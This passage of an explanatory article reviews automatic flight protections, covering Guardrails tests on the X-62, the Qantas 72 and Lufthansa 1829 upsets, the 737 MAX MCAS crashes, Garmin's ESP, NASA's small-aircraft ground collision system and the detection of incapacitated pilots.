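At a margin of about 220 feet, the command reaches 1 g and the dive stops getting steeper. Below that, the nose comes up even though the pilot is still pushing. A pilot who pushed harder and commanded 0 g would get down to about 140 feet before the dive stopped getting steeper, so the pilot's input still matters close to the limit. A larger β would make the blending happen over a narrower band, more like a switch.

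Like Guardrails, Edward Lee's Soft Walls pushed harder as the aircraft approached a forbidden zone. Guardrails also calculates whether the aircraft could still escape, and the pilot could disengage it in the tests.

### The X-62 tests

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62, a modified F-16 research aircraft that had taken part in the Auto ACAS program two decades earlier. They completed all 14 planned test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with pilots deliberately trying to break the limits. The backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter.

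In one test, the pilot tried to fly below a floor of 18,700 feet and above a ceiling of 22,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. The weight w never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the aircraft turned to fly alongside a virtual boundary. The pilot tried to roll toward the boundary for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft did not cross it. The longest test lasted ten minutes and combined a boundary, a floor and g limits.

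The aircraft exceeded its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g. Guardrails restricted only the command, and the aircraft's response briefly went beyond the command because its controls were more complicated than the simple model in the computer. A small safety margin would probably solve this.

A more noticeable drawback of the blending was that the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as control shifted between pilot and backup. Giving the backup more authority could have reduced the bobbing, but the researchers preferred to leave more to the pilot. Guardrails also began acting rather far from the floor, which would annoy a pilot flying low on purpose. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

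The fourteen successes are encouraging, but a method that worked only 81 percent of the time would have a one-in-twenty chance of producing them. The conditions were also simpler than those Auto GCAS and Auto ACAS have to handle. The floor was a flat, imaginary surface about three and a half miles up, so the tests did not show whether Guardrails could follow real terrain. There was also no other traffic. The researchers leave avoiding other aircraft to future work, which would need a different backup maneuver and a measure of the distance between the aircraft.

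They also intend Guardrails to supervise AI pilots. In principle it can, because it calculates a safe backup regardless of who or what produced the original command. AI agents already fly some test aircraft. *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026) reported in July that one had begun flying a modified F-16 with a human pilot on board who could switch control. But a human flew the X-62 in all the Guardrails tests, so Guardrails has not yet been tried with an AI pilot in a full-size aircraft.

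## Automatic protections that acted on false data, 2008 to 2020

Between 2008 and 2019, airliners of three types pitched down on their own because their computers were using a false angle of attack. On one flight 119 people were injured, on another nobody was hurt, and on two everyone on board died.

This section covers three systems that responded to apparent danger without waiting for the pilots, based on false measurements. None of them detects terrain or traffic. The two on Airbus aircraft included envelope protections, which lower the nose when the wing is close to a stall. The one on the Boeing 737 MAX was a handling function, which changed how heavy the controls felt.

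Airliners measure angle of attack with small vanes on the sides of the fuselage that swing to line up with the passing air. Recovering from a stall requires lowering the nose, so an automatic protection that acts on a false high reading can put an aircraft that is flying normally into a dive.

### Qantas 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On October 7, 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when one of the three units that supply air data to its flight computers began sending brief false values, or spikes, among the correct ones. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the unit was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Investigators never found the trigger and could not rule out a high-energy particle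 striking a chip.

The flight computers had a filter for bad data. For most measurements, they used the middle of the three values, which one faulty unit cannot move far. This method was less suitable for angle of attack because two of the three vanes were close together on the right side. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, those two could give similar wrong readings, and the middle value would then be wrong. The computers therefore averaged the readings from vane 1, on the left, and vane 2, on the right, and used vane 3 only as a check.

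If the reading from vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the reading stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they used the next readings from vanes 1 and 2 without comparing them with vane 3. A short spike could start the waiting period without causing the computers to reject the unit, and a second spike at the end of that period would then enter the average.

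| Moment | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the next 1.2 seconds | Spike, then normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| At 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | About 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually to 2.3° |

The middle of the three values would have been about 2.3° throughout, and the aircraft would have flown on undisturbed.

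At 26°, stall protection commanded four degrees of nose-down elevator. Another function, which counters a swept wing's tendency to pitch up at high speed, added six more.

The crew had little chance of preventing this. The autopilot disconnected two seconds after the spikes began, and the pilots then got stall warnings, overspeed warnings and a stream of fault messages. Only switching off the air data from the faulty unit would have helped, but the pilots received no message to do so.

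Two minutes later, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, and it lost 690 feet before returning to its altitude. Under three minutes after that, it pitched down again, less sharply, and lost 400 feet. The crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed safely.

The first pitch-down threw people against the ceiling and injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened.

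The design limited the damage. The computers detected inconsistencies in their own commands, and after the second pitch-down they switched to a mode without stall protection. Below 500 feet, stall protection acts only after a two-second delay, which would have given the computers time to reject a unit with a lasting error. In simulations just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet when the pilot did nothing.

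The ATSB judged the flaw hazardous rather than catastrophic. Certification guidance allows up to one hazardous event in 10 million flight hours. This was the only such event in 28 million hours on the A330 and A340, so the observed rate was acceptable. But a rate based on one event is uncertain, and the true rate could have been as high as about 1.7 in 10 million hours.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off the faulty air data, then redesigned the filter. The flaw dated from the early 1990s, when engineers changed the original filter to fix a problem found in flight tests. Design reviews, a safety assessment and simulations did not reveal it.

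### Lufthansa 1829: when the majority is wrong

On November 5, 2014, an Airbus A321 left Bilbao for Munich in the rain with 109 passengers. About eight minutes after takeoff, one of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze and stuck at 4.2 degrees, and a minute later another froze and stuck at 4.6, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*.

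The third vane still worked, but the computers rejected it because the two frozen vanes gave readings within half a degree of each other (*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*).

A reading of just over four degrees does not trigger stall protection at low speed. But a wing stalls at a smaller angle of attack as the aircraft nears the speed of sound, so the threshold for the protection falls too. As the A321 climbed, its Mach number rose until the threshold dropped below the frozen reading. From then on, the computers treated normal flight as the start of a stall.

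The pilots could see an odd rise in the band that marks the protection's minimum speed on the airspeed scale. Shortly before 31,000 feet, the copilot disconnected the autopilot, and the aircraft began to descend. The crew stopped the descent after about a minute, according to BFU's *Interim Report* (2015). By then the aircraft had lost 4,000 feet (AeroInside, *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014, loss of 4000 feet*, 2015).

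The protection stayed active after the descent stopped, so the pilot had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to fly level. The crew exchanged messages with the airline's maintenance staff and, at 8:59, most of an hour after the trouble began, switched off one of the air data units. The pilot no longer had to hold the stick back, and the crew flew on to Munich with nobody hurt.

The pilots still had a third of the stick's travel left, which another crew might not have had. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) quotes the European regulator's warning that in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back could not stop the descent.

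Regulators already knew about this danger. In 2012, all the vanes on another Airbus had jammed in a climb, and stall protection came on as the plane's Mach number increased. EASA (2012) gave A320-family crews an emergency procedure for turning off two of the three air data units if the protection band suddenly moved by more than 30 knots during a maneuver. This leaves the computers with too little data to run the protection. Regulators blamed the conical plates those vanes were mounted on, and a US Department of Transportation directive let airlines drop the procedure once they had fitted flat plates.

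After the Lufthansa flight, regulators again issued an emergency procedure, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* extended it to the A330 and A340. A later rule from the US Department of Transportation required airlines to inspect some vanes and replace others. Letting airlines drop the first procedure was probably a mistake, because it would have worked whatever caused the jamming, while installing flat plates removed only one known cause.

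### How MCAS worked

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and are mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall or in a hard turn, they would have made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, it pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the pilot had to pull harder. FAA (2020) gives the rate as 0.27 degrees per second and the largest single command as 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds.

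The original version of MCAS used angle-of-attack data from only one of the aircraft's two vanes. It did not compare the two, so one bad reading was enough to activate it.

MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with electric trim switches on the control wheel. When they released the switches, MCAS reset, and if the reading was still high, it moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. Each command started from the stabilizer's current position, and there was no limit on the total movement.

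Suppose a false reading persists and the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees after each 2.5-degree MCAS command. The stabilizer is one degree too far nose-down after the first cycle and two degrees after the second. The third command takes it to 4.5 degrees, nearly twice the largest single command. If the pilot never used the trim switches, MCAS would move the stabilizer only once. Short corrections, a natural response to a nose that keeps dropping, could therefore leave the aircraft worse off than no correction.

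After enough of these commands, the pilots could no longer counter them by pulling on the column. The column moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the stabilizer, and they could not overcome a stabilizer so far out of position.

### Two crashes in the 737 MAX

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize a false activation within seconds as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for. They could then trim the nose back up and disconnect the stabilizer's motor with two cutout switches.

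In October 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement vane that a repair shop had calibrated wrongly. When MCAS pushed the nose down, the crew used the cutout switches to stop it and continued to their destination. Their entry in the defect log was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault.

On October 29, the same aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The new crew struggled to control its pitch while the false reading set off other warnings. They lost control, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

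The *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, describes MCAS as a system that had not been disclosed to the crew, who had to diagnose it in a few minutes. Boeing had meant the 737 MAX's alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack vanes to be standard, but because of a software error, it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

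Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the crash and that design alone would not have caused it.

After reviewing the flight before the crash, the FAA concluded that an average crew with no knowledge of MCAS could identify the problem and handle it with existing procedures. This conclusion relied heavily on one crew's success, even though the next crew had failed in the same aircraft. On November 7, the agency ordered pilots to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure while Boeing worked on the software.

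Four months later, on March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. False angle-of-attack data had activated MCAS again. Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days.

Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report gave MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The US National Transportation Safety Board accepted that MCAS had contributed, but NTSB (2023) objected that the report gave too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design.

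Better training might well have saved the second aircraft, but that does little to excuse the design. One of the three crews in these events recovered. A system that depends on the crew to diagnose a fault quickly and correctly has to work for ordinary crews performing below their best, with several other warnings sounding.

The cutout switches also solved less of the problem than they seemed to. They turn off the motor, but pilots then have to turn the stabilizer with a hand wheel, which takes more effort at high speed. The later checklist therefore includes a reminder to control airspeed and a note that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn.

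### The redesign

Boeing's new software compares the readings from the two vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight. Smaller differences are normal because air does not always flow the same way past both sides of the fuselage, where the vanes are mounted.

MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold, and the angle must fall well below the threshold before MCAS can act again. Pilots can interrupt the command with the trim switches, but using them no longer triggers a new one. A separate limit on the stabilizer's total movement ensures pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the column alone. Boeing also made the two flight control computers check each other's stabilizer commands, in case a computer, rather than a vane, fails.

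The FAA required that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. The original design had assumed that the crew would respond quickly. The agency also approved new training and eight new or revised procedures, and cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020. The disagreement alert now works on every 737 MAX.

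With two vanes, a computer can detect that one is wrong but cannot identify which one. Switching MCAS off when they disagree is reasonable, because the aircraft still flies without it and the controls feel too light only in conditions that airliners rarely meet. Stall protection is more valuable, so there is good reason to give it a third vane that lets it keep working after one fails.

The new MCAS can still run on one vane if the computers detect an electrical failure in the other. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and even then MCAS could move the stabilizer by no more than 2.5 degrees.

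### Independent sensors and limited authority

Comparing sensors and discarding the odd one out, often called voting, works only if the sensors fail independently. Suppose each vane sticks once in 100,000 flight hours, an invented figure. If the failures are independent, the chance that two of three vanes stick in the same hour is

3 × (1/100,000)² = 3 in 10 billion

If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects two vanes at once, the chance of a double failure rises to about one in 10 million, more than 300 times higher. According to the ATSB, Airbus had judged a double failure on the A330 and A340 extremely improbable. But vanes on the same aircraft fly through the same rain and get the same maintenance. The Flight Safety Foundation describes how water froze inside two vanes of an A320 near Perpignan, France, in 2008, three days after workers had rinsed the aircraft.

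More vanes of the same kind would do little about this. A better check uses a different measurement. In steady flight with the wings level,

climb angle = pitch − angle of attack

An aircraft flying level with its nose two degrees up must have an angle of attack of about two degrees. A reading of 26 degrees would mean that it was descending at an angle of 24 degrees, which could immediately be ruled out using the altimeter. This check would have caught the Qantas error. The error in the Lufthansa vanes would have been harder to catch, because readings of just over four degrees are plausible.

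No check catches every error, so the amount of control a system has matters as much as its sensors. On the Qantas flight, the false command lasted less than two seconds and could not grow much larger. MCAS could keep adding commands until the pilots did not have enough elevator left to counter them. The engineers who built Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm above preventing crashes, a requirement the original MCAS would have failed.

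Pilots also need to know that a system exists and how to stop it. In December 2008, another Qantas A330 developed the same air data fault as flight 72, but its crew had Airbus's new procedure and switched off the faulty data after 28 seconds, before it could cause a pitch-down. The Lufthansa crew needed help from the ground and most of an hour to work out a similar solution.

### Do these accidents condemn automatic protection?

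People sometimes miss real stalls, which is an argument for letting computers push the nose down, even though a pilot could reasonably conclude from these reports that no computer should be able to. In July 2012, an Air France A321 lost speed on its approach to Paris without either pilot noticing, and stall protection came on. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014), from France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, records no injuries or damage. The protection responded to a real danger, but this doesn't prove that it prevented a crash, because the crew might have noticed in time anyway.

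Airlines and manufacturers do not seem to publish a count of saves by stall protection comparable to the Air Force's list of Auto GCAS saves. The benefit of stall protection is therefore much harder to measure than its failures, which investigators document in long official reports.

Even so, the filter flaw in the Airbus A330 and A340 injured 119 people and killed nobody in 28 million flight hours. If stall protection prevented even one fatal crash in that time, it did far more good than harm.

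The same reasoning counts heavily against the original MCAS. It was meant to make the column feel heavier in a few unusual conditions, so it probably could have prevented few accidents, and it contributed to 346 deaths. In the test described earlier, its benefit was small and C, the harm from an unneeded maneuver, was as large as the loss in a crash. Automatic action was therefore hard to justify unless its authority was small enough for any pilot to overcome.

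## Stability and terrain protection in light aircraft, 2010 to 2026

Most light aircraft have mechanical controls, with no computer between the pilot and the control surfaces, so their makers cannot add envelope protection the way Airbus did. In the 1990s, the engineer Noel Duerksen helped develop a fly-by-wire version of the Beechcraft Bonanza, a small single-engine aircraft, for a NASA program. The aircraft flew successfully, but no maker of light aircraft adopted the technology.

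Light aircraft need protection more than airliners do. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that general aviation, which includes most private and training flights, accounted for 62 percent of civil flying hours between 2000 and 2019 but more than 95 percent of the deaths. A private pilot often flies without a copilot who might notice a mistake, in an aircraft that climbs slowly and may have only one airspeed probe. The owner also pays for any safety equipment, and Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* suggests that many owners would hesitate to spend a lot on a device that helps one pilot in thousands.

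### How Garmin's system pushes back

Duerksen later designed Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP) for Garmin, a US avionics company. It uses the autopilot's servos, the motors that move the control cables, while the autopilot is off. The FAA first approved it in late 2010, for the King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop.

ESP does nothing while the aircraft stays within set limits of bank, pitch and speed. Beyond a limit, the servos push the controls back toward normal flight, and they push harder as the aircraft goes further past the limit. A pilot who is already correcting the problem feels no resistance.

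The limits vary between aircraft. In home-built aircraft, the installer can set the bank limit from 45 to 60 degrees, according to Garmin's *G3X/G3X Touch Install Manual*. ESP switches off below 200 feet to avoid interfering with takeoffs and landings.

Pilots can override ESP in three ways. They can push harder than the servos, which have a mechanical limit on their force. They can hold down the autopilot disconnect switch, but the push returns when they let go if the aircraft is still outside its limits. They can also disable ESP on a settings screen, but it comes back on the next time someone powers up the avionics.

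If the pilot doesn't respond, ESP can hand over to the autopilot. In three small Cessnas, according to Garmin's *Pilot's Operating Handbook and FAA Approved Airplane Flight Manual Supplement* (2019), this happens when ESP has been active for at least half of the last 20 seconds, so ten seconds of continuous activity should be enough. A voice announces "Engaging autopilot", and the autopilot levels the wings and stops any climb or descent. General Aviation News (2015) described a version for home-built aircraft in which the autopilot took over after 15 seconds.

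### A steepening turn

A pilot who overshoots the runway while turning toward it may bank more steeply to get back. Garmin's guide for the Cessna T240, a fast single-engine aircraft, gives the bank angles at which ESP acts. The table adds the stall speed in a level turn at each angle for an aircraft that stalls at 60 knots in straight flight, calculated as 60 ÷ √(cos bank).

| Bank | What ESP does | Stall speed |
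|---|---|---|
| 30° | Nothing yet | 64 knots |
| 45° | Starts pushing toward level | 71 knots |
| 60° | Pushes harder | 85 knots |
| 75° | Disengages | 118 knots |

Once ESP starts pushing at 45 degrees of bank, it continues until the bank falls to 30 degrees. If it stopped at 45 degrees, the servos would keep switching on and off around that angle.

At 80 knots, the aircraft would stall at a bank of about 56 degrees, and the pilot feels ESP's push 11 degrees before that. At 70 knots, it would stall at about 43 degrees, before the bank limit takes effect. A slow aircraft therefore also needs ESP's separate protection against flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack.

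The autopilot cannot engage at a bank steeper than 75 degrees, so a disoriented pilot who rolls past that angle gets no help. The fighter system could recover an F-16 that was upside down.

A pilot from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association tried a similar turn in a Cirrus SR22 with Garmin staff on board. In AOPA's *Avionics*, he estimated the push at 10 pounds at 45 degrees of bank and 20 pounds at 60. ESP brought the aircraft back to 30 degrees each time, though he could overpower it with effort.

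Garmin's test pilot then trimmed the aircraft to roll left at high power and let go of the controls. ESP stopped the roll at 45 degrees and raised the nose when the speed reached 185 knots. The aircraft circled in a 30-degree bank, alternately climbing and descending, until the autopilot leveled it after 20 seconds. Without automatic intervention, a spiral can keep steepening until the aircraft breaks up or hits the ground.

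### Unwanted pushes in training

Like Soft Walls, the proposed system for keeping airliners out of forbidden zones, ESP pushes harder as the danger grows. But a pilot can always overpower ESP, so an unneeded push usually does little harm. It is most likely to be a nuisance in training, when pilots exceed the limits on purpose.

In the United States, trainee commercial pilots practice full-circle turns at a bank of about 50 degrees. At 100 knots, such a turn takes 28 seconds. With a 45-degree limit, ESP would push against the student almost from the start, and the autopilot could take over after ten seconds. The instructor therefore has to disable ESP before the lesson or have the student hold down the switch.

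Pilots who fly a mixed fleet can easily forget which aircraft have Garmin's Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP). Civil Air Patrol's *CAP Cessna 172S Introduction* warns that Garmin added ESP to the Cessna 172 in 2019 and that aircraft with the same model of display may or may not have it. Airline crews who switch between A320s with and without the automatic TCAS mode have the same problem, but a surprise is more dangerous in an airliner.

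AOPA's reporter looked for situations in which he would have to fight ESP and found none. But this was a single demonstration arranged by the manufacturer, which is little evidence of how instructors and owners feel after years of lessons. Nobody seems to have surveyed them as Lyons and colleagues surveyed fighter pilots, so complaints about unwanted pushes remain anecdotal.

Positive Control, an older system on light aircraft from the American manufacturer Mooney, interfered more than ESP. This simple autopilot kept the wings level whenever the pilot was not pressing a button on the control wheel, so every ordinary turn required holding the button or pushing against the system. According to Plane & Pilot's *How Safe Is Light Plane Envelope Protection?*, ESP is also always on, but it is more sophisticated and covers speed and pitch as well as bank. Because ESP acts only when the aircraft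 reaches a limit, most pilots will rarely notice it on a normal flight, which gives them less reason to turn it off.

### Does ESP prevent accidents?

Plane & Pilot reports that thousands of aircraft have Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP), but no one has published a count of the accidents it has prevented or a comparison of accident rates with and without it. The case for ESP rests on demonstrations and on loss of control being the largest category of fatal accidents in general aviation.

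A comparison would need many flight hours because fatal accidents are rare. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2019. At that rate, a thousand aircraft that each flew 100 hours a year would have about one fatal accident a year from all causes. The aircraft with ESP have probably flown enough by now for a comparison to detect a large effect, but somebody would have to collect their hours and adjust for differences between newer and older aircraft and between their owners.

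ESP can also act on false data. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) describes how ice in the airspeed probe could make an envelope protection system pitch the aircraft down to prevent a stall that isn't happening. False data also activated MCAS on the 737 MAX, but a pilot can overpower ESP's servos.

Garmin tells pilots to make sure ESP is off before takeoff or landing if the GPS has failed, presumably because the system might not detect that the aircraft is below 200 feet.

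ESP does not protect against terrain. If a "Pull up" warning sounds in one of the Cessnas, Garmin requires the pilot to disconnect the autopilot immediately and fly the escape by hand. The automatic leveling also does not account for the ground ahead, so it can bring an aircraft with an unconscious pilot out of a spiral and then fly it level toward a hillside.

### NASA's smaller ground collision system

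NASA engineers tried to fill this gap with a version of Auto GCAS for small aircraft, which needed a terrain map that would fit on cheap hardware. Tech Briefs' *Creating the Future* reports that Mark Skoog's compression method shrank a 22-megabyte map to 4.4 kilobytes. Earlier compression had reduced the same map only to 5.5 megabytes. Skoog's method lets engineers choose how much error to allow in each region of the map.

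The escape maneuver also had to change, because a fighter can pull up hard over almost any ridge but a light aircraft often can't climb fast enough. Suppose a ridge rises 1,000 feet above an aircraft that flies at 90 knots and climbs at 700 feet per minute. The climb takes 86 seconds, so it has to start more than two nautical miles from the ridge. A turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 1,240 feet, so even with two seconds to roll into it, the aircraft can turn parallel to the ridge in about a quarter of a nautical mile.

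NASA's system therefore predicts three escape paths: a climbing left turn, a straight climb and a climbing right turn. It waits until only one remains safe, then flies that one. A system that could only climb would have to interrupt the pilot much earlier.

In May 2012, NASA tested an automatic ground collision avoidance system on a small drone, with the software running on an Android smartphone connected to the autopilot. The drone repeatedly pulled up or turned sharply away from mountains and ridges, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012). NASA later demonstrated similar systems on a Cirrus SR22.

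A phone is cheap, but in most light aircraft it cannot move the controls. When NASA let about two dozen volunteer pilots try the app in a simulator at the AirVenture air show, the app warned them of terrain and showed them how to maneuver, according to AVweb's *NASA Tests CFIT App At Oshkosh*. This improves on a bare "Pull up" because the pilot doesn't have to choose a direction, but the pilot still has to notice the alert and act on it.

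### Good protection, too many interruptions

The FAA funded two projects that tested the fully automatic version. LeClair and colleagues connected NASA's software to a commercial autopilot and autothrottle and flew the system for 61.3 hours on 53 flights. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real controlled-flight-into-terrain accidents. They reported few nuisance activations, even at 500 feet above the ground, but found critical deficiencies in the software.

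The researchers proposed a limit of one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours of cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains, but they flew far too few hours to test it. Even with no nuisance activations in 61 hours, the true rate could have been as high as one every 20 hours.

Hook and colleagues at the University of Tulsa tested an automatic avoidance system using simulations and recorded flights. In more than 60,000 random simulated situations with a Cessna 172, the system prevented 98.45 percent of the collisions. Right turns worked 98.78 percent of the time, straight climbs 97.65 percent and left turns 96.61 percent. Left turns probably did worse because the software predicted their paths less accurately. Many of the failures began with the aircraft near stall speed in steep mountains, where it could barely climb or turn.

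The team looked for nuisance activations using the positions that Cessna 172s had broadcast on more than 8,000 real flights around Van Nuys, California. They calculated that the system would have intervened needlessly at least once on 34 percent of the flights, mostly near airports.

The software already ignored terrain inside a rectangle around each runway. In the data for March 2021, this cut activations from 3,482 to 1,819. That still left about two per flight hour, many of them while pilots were flying circuits of the airport or practicing emergency landings, when an unexpected pull-up could be dangerous.

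Some of these activations may not have been real, because the team estimated bank and pitch from positions broadcast about once a second and had no wind data. The flights also included a lot of training. Even so, the result is a serious warning because it comes from flights by ordinary pilots rather than a test team. In the simulations, the aircraft usually cleared the ground comfortably, which suggests that the system's high protection rate came partly from acting too early.

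### How many deaths could it prevent?

Hook and colleagues cite an estimate that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26.2 percent of fatal general aviation accidents, or about 110 deaths a year. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), a US group of government and industry representatives, counts about 40 controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents in a typical year, half of them fatal. At two deaths per fatal accident, these would kill about 40 people a year, which is hard to reconcile with the estimate of 110.

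The larger estimate also includes accidents that began with deliberate low flying, flight into cloud or loss of control. A terrain system might prevent some of these, but LeClair and colleagues would not require it to recover an aircraft that is already out of control. The figure of 110 therefore looks optimistic, and it applies only if every aircraft has a working system.

### Why it is not standard equipment

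LeClair and colleagues blame regulations, technology and cost for the delay. Technology is now the smallest of these obstacles for a new aircraft with a digital autopilot, although nuisance activations still need to be reduced. An older aircraft with mechanical instruments would first need an autopilot.

On regulation, they argue that the FAA should judge the system by the total number of collisions, as it does for TCAS:

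risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

The collisions that occur when the system is in use include those it cannot prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. Suppose a fleet would have 40 collisions without the system. If the system cannot act in eight of them, fails to prevent two and causes one new collision, the ratio of collisions with the system to collisions without it is 11/40, or about 0.28. A ratio below 1 means the system reduces the number of collisions.

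The researchers would allow one activation that creates a risk of collision per 100,000 hours in cruise, and one per 10,000 hours near airports. The cruise limit is about equal to general aviation's fatal accident rate, and only some of those accidents are controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). The proposal is therefore safe only if pilots stop nearly all of these activations before they become crashes. They expect pilots to do so in clear daylight, but acknowledge that it is harder in cloud, where a pilot has to compare instruments to find out whether the system is wrong.

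They also point out that the FAA has already approved automatic engagement of the autopilot for envelope protection and for Emergency Autoland, which lands an aircraft whose pilot is incapacitated. This is a fair argument for consistency, but it would be more persuasive if the accident record showed that the approved systems had worked.

### The November 2026 warning

On November 16, 2026, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned pilots that relying on autopilots and losing skill at flying by hand can contribute to controlled flight into terrain. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that autopilots can hide a buildup of ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor while they hold heading and altitude. Some autopilots cannot compare the aircraft's position with the terrain. The committee advised pilots to practice flying by hand and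 to know how to disconnect the automation quickly.

A 2021 outline from the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee (GAJSC), carried in Arizona Pilots Association's *CFIT & Overreliance on Automation*, already contained the same finding, so the 2026 warning does not show that the problem is getting worse. In *Avoiding Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents*, the committee also credits better cockpit technology with a dramatic fall in controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents over 20 years.

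The warning is about ordinary autopilots, which follow a selected path even if it leads into a mountain. Practice at hand flying helps a pilot whose autopilot fails or disconnects, but it helps less when the pilot doesn't know that the ground is rising ahead. In the committee's study of 41 accidents involving controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), 11 involved pilots who were flying by sight and continued into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 were fatal, although six of the pilots were rated to fly on instruments.

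## Aircraft that take over from an incapacitated crew, 2005 to 2026

An ordinary autopilot keeps flying even when everyone in the cockpit is unconscious. On August 14, 2005, Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737, left Larnaca, Cyprus, with its pressurization control set to manual, and the cabin air thinned as the aircraft climbed. A warning horn sounded, but the pilots misunderstood it because the same horn also signaled a wrong takeoff setting. Lack of oxygen, or hypoxia, soon disabled them. The autopilot leveled off at 34,000 feet, flew to Athens and circled until the fuel ran out and the aircraft crashed, killing all 121 people on board.

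At high altitude, a person may have 15 seconds or less to put on an oxygen mask, according to Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023). After that, lack of oxygen leaves them unable to act on a warning.

Hypoxia can also impair a pilot who is still talking. The FAA's *Socata TMB 700* describes a private flight in a single-engine turboprop from Rochester, New York, in September 2014. At 28,000 feet, the pilot told a controller that he had an incorrect indication and asked to descend to 18,000 feet. The controller cleared him only to 25,000. When asked whether he was declaring an emergency, he answered, "Not yet, but we will let you know." He and his wife later stopped responding, and the aircraft flew past Florida and crashed off Jamaica, killing them both.

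An accident in October 1999 inspired Garmin to develop an automatic landing system. A Learjet 35 carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, flew for nearly four hours with nobody answering the radio, and crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Phil Straub, then a software engineer at Garmin and later the head of its aviation division, told The Air Current that he had wondered what would have happened to him in that situation.

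### How a machine infers incapacity

Most of these systems use indirect evidence to infer whether a pilot is conscious, and each kind of evidence can be misleading.

| Evidence | Incapacity it can miss | Fit pilots it can mistake for incapacitated ones |
|---|---|---|
| High cabin altitude | A heart attack in a normally pressurized cabin | Pilots wearing oxygen masks |
| Prolonged unstable flight | A pilot who collapses with the autopilot on | A pilot practicing steep turns |
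| No response to prompts | A seizure that moves the controls | A pilot too busy to answer |

Cabin altitude is the height at which the outside air has the same pressure as the cabin air. Airbus gives the normal value in cruise as about 6,000 to 8,000 feet. A much higher value shows that the crew is in danger, but not whether they have put on their oxygen masks.

Inactivity on its own is weak evidence of incapacitation, because a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time while the autopilot flies. A system can therefore prompt the pilot to respond. According to the Cirrus manual for the SR22, a single-engine piston aircraft, the display shows the message "Are you alert?" If the pilot does not respond within a minute, a hypoxia caution appears with a double chime. After another minute, a continuous tone warns of an automatic descent, which begins a minute later.

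The three minutes give a distracted pilot plenty of time to respond. A hypoxic pilot may have passed out by then, and the descent is meant to bring the aircraft to an altitude where the pilot can recover. Unlike a cabin altitude sensor, prompts rely on the pilot's answers, so they would not necessarily have detected the trouble on the 2014 flight from Rochester, when the pilot was still answering questions.

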